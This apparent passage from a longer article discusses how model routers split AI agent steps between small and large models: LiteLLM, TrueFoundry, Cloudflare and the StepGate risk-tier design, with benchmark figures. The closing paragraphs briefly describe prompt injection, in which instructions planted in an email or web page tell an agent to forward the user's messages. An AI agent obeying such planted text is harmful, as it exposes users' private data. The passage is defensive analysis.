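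Escalation can close this gap with few calls to the large model if the small model's errors fall mostly on a few steps that the router can identify. Suppose the small model has a 99% chance of getting each of seven steps right and an 86% chance on each of the other three, which still averages about 95%. Sending those three steps to the large model raises the chance of finishing from 59% to 90%. Sending three steps chosen at random raises it only to about 68%.

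Real errors are less independent than this. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested two Qwen models on 100 tasks in a simulated environment with a calendar, email, files and web search. The tasks took 4.1 steps on average. The middle column shows how many tasks each model would finish if errors were independent and every task took the average number of steps.

| Model | Actions correct | Tasks finished if errors were independent | Tasks actually finished |
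|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.5% | 24% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 91.0% | 68% | 82% |

The middle column is too low because the tasks varied from one step to eight, but even the most favourable mix of lengths would raise it only to 42% and 72%. The errors probably clustered in the same difficult tasks, or the agents recovered from some of them. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates the failures, but its direction is right, because the gap between the models grew from about 20 points per action to 34 points per task.

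### Earlier messages, higher tiers and stuck agents

LiteLLM's router uses a small language model to sort each message into a tier. To handle replies such as "Yes, go ahead", this classifier now receives up to three previous messages by default. Lo tested the change on 36 follow-ups that make sense only in context. The classifier assigned the intended tier to 14% of them with no earlier messages, 47% with one and 78% with two. Giving it more than two made no further difference.

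These figures measure agreement with labels, and the test never ran the models that the router chose. The labels also rest on the assumption that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves. This is sensible, but it favours the remedy, as Lo acknowledges. Lo estimates that the change raised the cost of answering 1,000 requests in the set of short replies from $2.87 to about $6.50, because fewer went to the cheapest model.

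By default, the classifier receives only the user's messages, with each earlier one cut to at most 200 characters. If a user writes "Tidy up my inbox", the agent proposes to delete 4,000 emails permanently, and the user replies "Yes", the classifier receives the two user messages but not the agent's plan. Developers can include the agent's messages, but LiteLLM leaves this setting off because it would change which tier is chosen for existing customers, and therefore how much they spend.

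TrueFoundry, another gateway company, rates every new message and moves the conversation to a higher tier if the message is harder, but never moves it back down (Jain, 2026, *Introducing Auto Routing on the TrueFoundry AI Gateway*). If the request for a plan goes to the large model, "Yes, go ahead" goes there too. The rule doesn't help when the first message already looks simple, as "Tidy up my inbox" might.

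It can also become expensive in long conversations. If the router wrongly rates 5% of easy messages as hard, a conversation of 20 easy messages has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of moving up by the end. This kind of mistake is safer than the reverse, but it reduces the savings that justified the router. Jain reports savings of 80% on traffic resembling real use, including agents, and "no compromise on quality". TrueFoundry had no correct answers to grade that traffic against, so the claim about quality rests on 550 prompts from academic benchmarks.

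Keeping a conversation on one model also saves the cost of having a second model reread the history. A provider's prompt cache stores the results of processing a conversation, but TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing* explains that each cache works for only one model. Returning to an earlier model is cheaper because its cache is often still usable. Lo reports that this was true for 97.4% of 4,684 such returns when caches lasted five minutes. LiteLLM has therefore stopped tying each session to its first model by default, so the router can move a session to a larger model when the work gets harder, but also back to a smaller one.

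A third remedy is to escalate only after signs of trouble. LiteLLM's *Auto Router* describes a feature that moves a request up one tier when the agent is stuck in a retry loop. Like a cascade, it uses evidence from the small model's attempt, so it can help even if every message in the conversation looked easy. But it detects only failures that make the agent try again. For example, an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong Sarah gets confirmation that the email was sent and moves on to the next step.

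LiteLLM also reports that its router solved 16 of 21 programming tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, as many as Claude Opus 5, at 27% lower cost. But 21 tasks are too few to rule out that the router is noticeably worse than Opus.

### A complexity score that predicted almost nothing

All these ratings depend on how well the router recognises a hard message. The method that needs the least computation uses fixed rules. TrueFoundry's default classifier looks for programming words, technical vocabulary, phrases such as "step by step", long prompts, numbered lists and more than three question marks. The message "Yes, go ahead" has none of these features. LiteLLM also offers a rule-based score, but that score doesn't use the router's new access to earlier messages.

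LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* found that its rule-based score was almost useless even for standalone prompts. LiteLLM had three Gemini models answer the same 300 prompts, covering chat, reasoning and programming. A judging model compared each router's answers with those of the most expensive model, counting a tie as half a win. A program could check the answers to 90 reasoning questions. A control used each model as often as the tuned rule-based router did, but assigned them to prompts at random.

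| Method | Win rate against the most expensive model | Reasoning questions right, out of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model for everything | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Router that compares prompts with labelled examples | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Cheapest model for everything | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Rule-based router, tuned | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Random control | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

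On a separate set of 100 prompts, the rule-based score had an AUROC of 0.52 for predicting whether the cheapest model would do well enough. On chat prompts it was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. The score mostly reflected the type of prompt. Routing by the score sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, though that model did well enough on only half of the chat prompts.

The rule-based router cost almost 16 times as much as using the cheapest model for everything, and its answers were worse. This was partly because the middle model cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and got 18 fewer reasoning questions right. LiteLLM had an interest in the result because it also sells the better router, but it had little reason to invent such a poor result for its own product. The test used one answer per prompt and included no agent tasks, but a difficulty score that fails to identify hard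 standalone prompts is unlikely to work better on a message like "Yes, go ahead".

### Stakes as a separate score

Routing tasks by difficulty alone ignores how much harm a mistake could do. "Delete the old backups" is easy to carry out, but a mistake may be impossible to undo. Most routers for agents don't measure this risk. *AgentRouter* (2026) picks a model for each step based on five features: the type of task, the depth of reasoning, the number of tool calls, the output format and how full the model's context is. None of these measures how much damage an error would do. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that agents with several models used them mainly to save money. Only one component, the Guardian, used a second model for safety.

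On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced a public test version of its Auto Router. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request for its stakes, as well as its complexity, ambiguity and dependence on context. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes choosing a model as balancing the expected quality of the answer against the price of its tokens.

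In Cloudflare's own benchmark, InfoQ reports, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a failure costs. For every 100 tasks, the router saves two thirds of the Opus bill and adds ten failures. The saving per extra failure is therefore:

(100 × 2/3) / 10 ≈ 6.7 times the cost of one task on Opus

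If a task costs 50 cents on Opus, routing saves about $3.30 for each extra failure. A developer might accept that for a draft that someone will read anyway. It's a bad trade if an employee has to spend half an hour repairing the damage, and a worse one if the damage is permanent. A reliable stakes score would help by limiting the extra failures to tasks where they do little harm.

InfoQ reports that some practitioners doubt a router can still identify the stakes late in a long agent session. The doubt is reasonable, because the information that makes an action dangerous may appear long before the message that triggers it. Suppose a user mentions at the start that a database holds live patient records, then writes "OK, run the clean-up" forty messages later. A router given only the three previous messages would not receive the warning. Lo's finding that two earlier messages were enough is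 weak evidence about this case, since one of the three sets of conversations in that test consisted only of second messages.

Giving the router the whole session might not help either. Agents often replace a long history with a summary, and *Inside the Scaffold* reports that the coding agent Aider uses its weaker model to write summaries. If that model leaves out the remark about patient records, the remark won't reach a stronger model that takes over later. TrueFoundry's rule of never moving down would preserve a high rating from the first message, but only if the classifier had detected the stakes then. A safer design would store such warnings separately from the summarised history and give them to the router at every step.

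### Judging the action instead of the message

A router can avoid some of this trouble by looking at what the agent is about to do. In Younesi's system, StepGate, the small model proposes an action, such as sending a particular email to a particular address. Before the action runs, a small program estimates the chance that it is wrong. The program uses the small model's token probabilities, checks whether the action has all the required details, and may ask the model for further proposals to see whether they match. The system carries out actions with a low estimated chance of error, retries doubtful ones locally, and sends the most doubtful to the larger model.

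StepGate also assigns each action to a risk tier and demands more certainty for risky ones:

| Risk tier | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Search the calendar |
| R1 | Easy to undo | Write a draft email without sending it |
| R2 | Visible to others, or affects money or privacy | Send an email to someone outside the organisation |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to undo | Delete a file permanently |

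The tier depends on the details of the action as well as the tool, so deleting one email can rank differently from deleting every email in a folder. The small model doesn't choose its own tier. Under this scheme, the system doesn't need to rate "Yes, go ahead", because it rates each deletion or email that follows.

On the 100 simulated tasks, Younesi compared StepGate with other ways of dividing actions between the two models. One of these, "repeated proposals", escalates an action to the large model when several attempts by the small model disagree.

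| Method | Actions sent to the larger model | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
| One choice of model for each task | 30% | 57% |
| Random actions | 30% | 60% |
| Repeated proposals | 38% | 66% |
| StepGate | 30% | 69% |
| Larger model only | 100% | 82% |

StepGate clearly beat choosing a model once for the whole task, which supports choosing again at every step. Its nine-point lead over random escalation is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8 points. Its estimates of error may have been no better than random choice for deciding when to escalate.

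Younesi counted wrong risky actions in a separate test of 52 single-step tasks. The small model alone made eight wrong actions of tier R2 or above. StepGate made two, the same as the larger model alone, and random escalation made about six. The router that used only the request to choose a model made eight, though it sent 42% of tasks to the larger model. This is the most relevant result for safety, but the numbers are tiny and the test contained no R3 actions, which would do the most damage. Removing the risk tiers from StepGate while keeping the same share of escalations raised the count from two to three, a difference too small to show whether the tiers help.

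In this test, using a larger local model helped more than adding StepGate. A local model with 3 billion parameters completed 88.5% of the single-step tasks without escalation, compared with 82.7% for StepGate with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Another router for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also reached 88.5%, in a setting meant to escalate half of the steps. The 3-billion-parameter model needed about 6 gigabytes of memory instead of 3, which is a lot for a phone. The model that handled escalated steps had only 7 billion parameters, so a phone paired with a leading server model would have more to gain from escalation.

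An attacker can also plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, such as an order to forward the user's messages, and a check for ordinary errors may miss the attack. A model that follows the instructions may produce a well-formed action with no sign of doubt for the router to detect. LiteLLM's classifier leaves tool output out of the earlier messages it reads. Text on a malicious page therefore can't steer the router to a weaker model, but the router also can't detect that the agent has just read something suspicious.

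Good results on calendar and email tasks don't show that a small model can resist such instructions, so a developer has to test for this separately. The larger model may follow them too, so escalation alone is weak protection for R3 actions. Younesi's design lets the application require a person's confirmation however certain the model seems. The confirmation request should state exactly what the agent will do, for example "Permanently delete 4,000 emails?" rather than "Continue?", so that the user can make a better decision.
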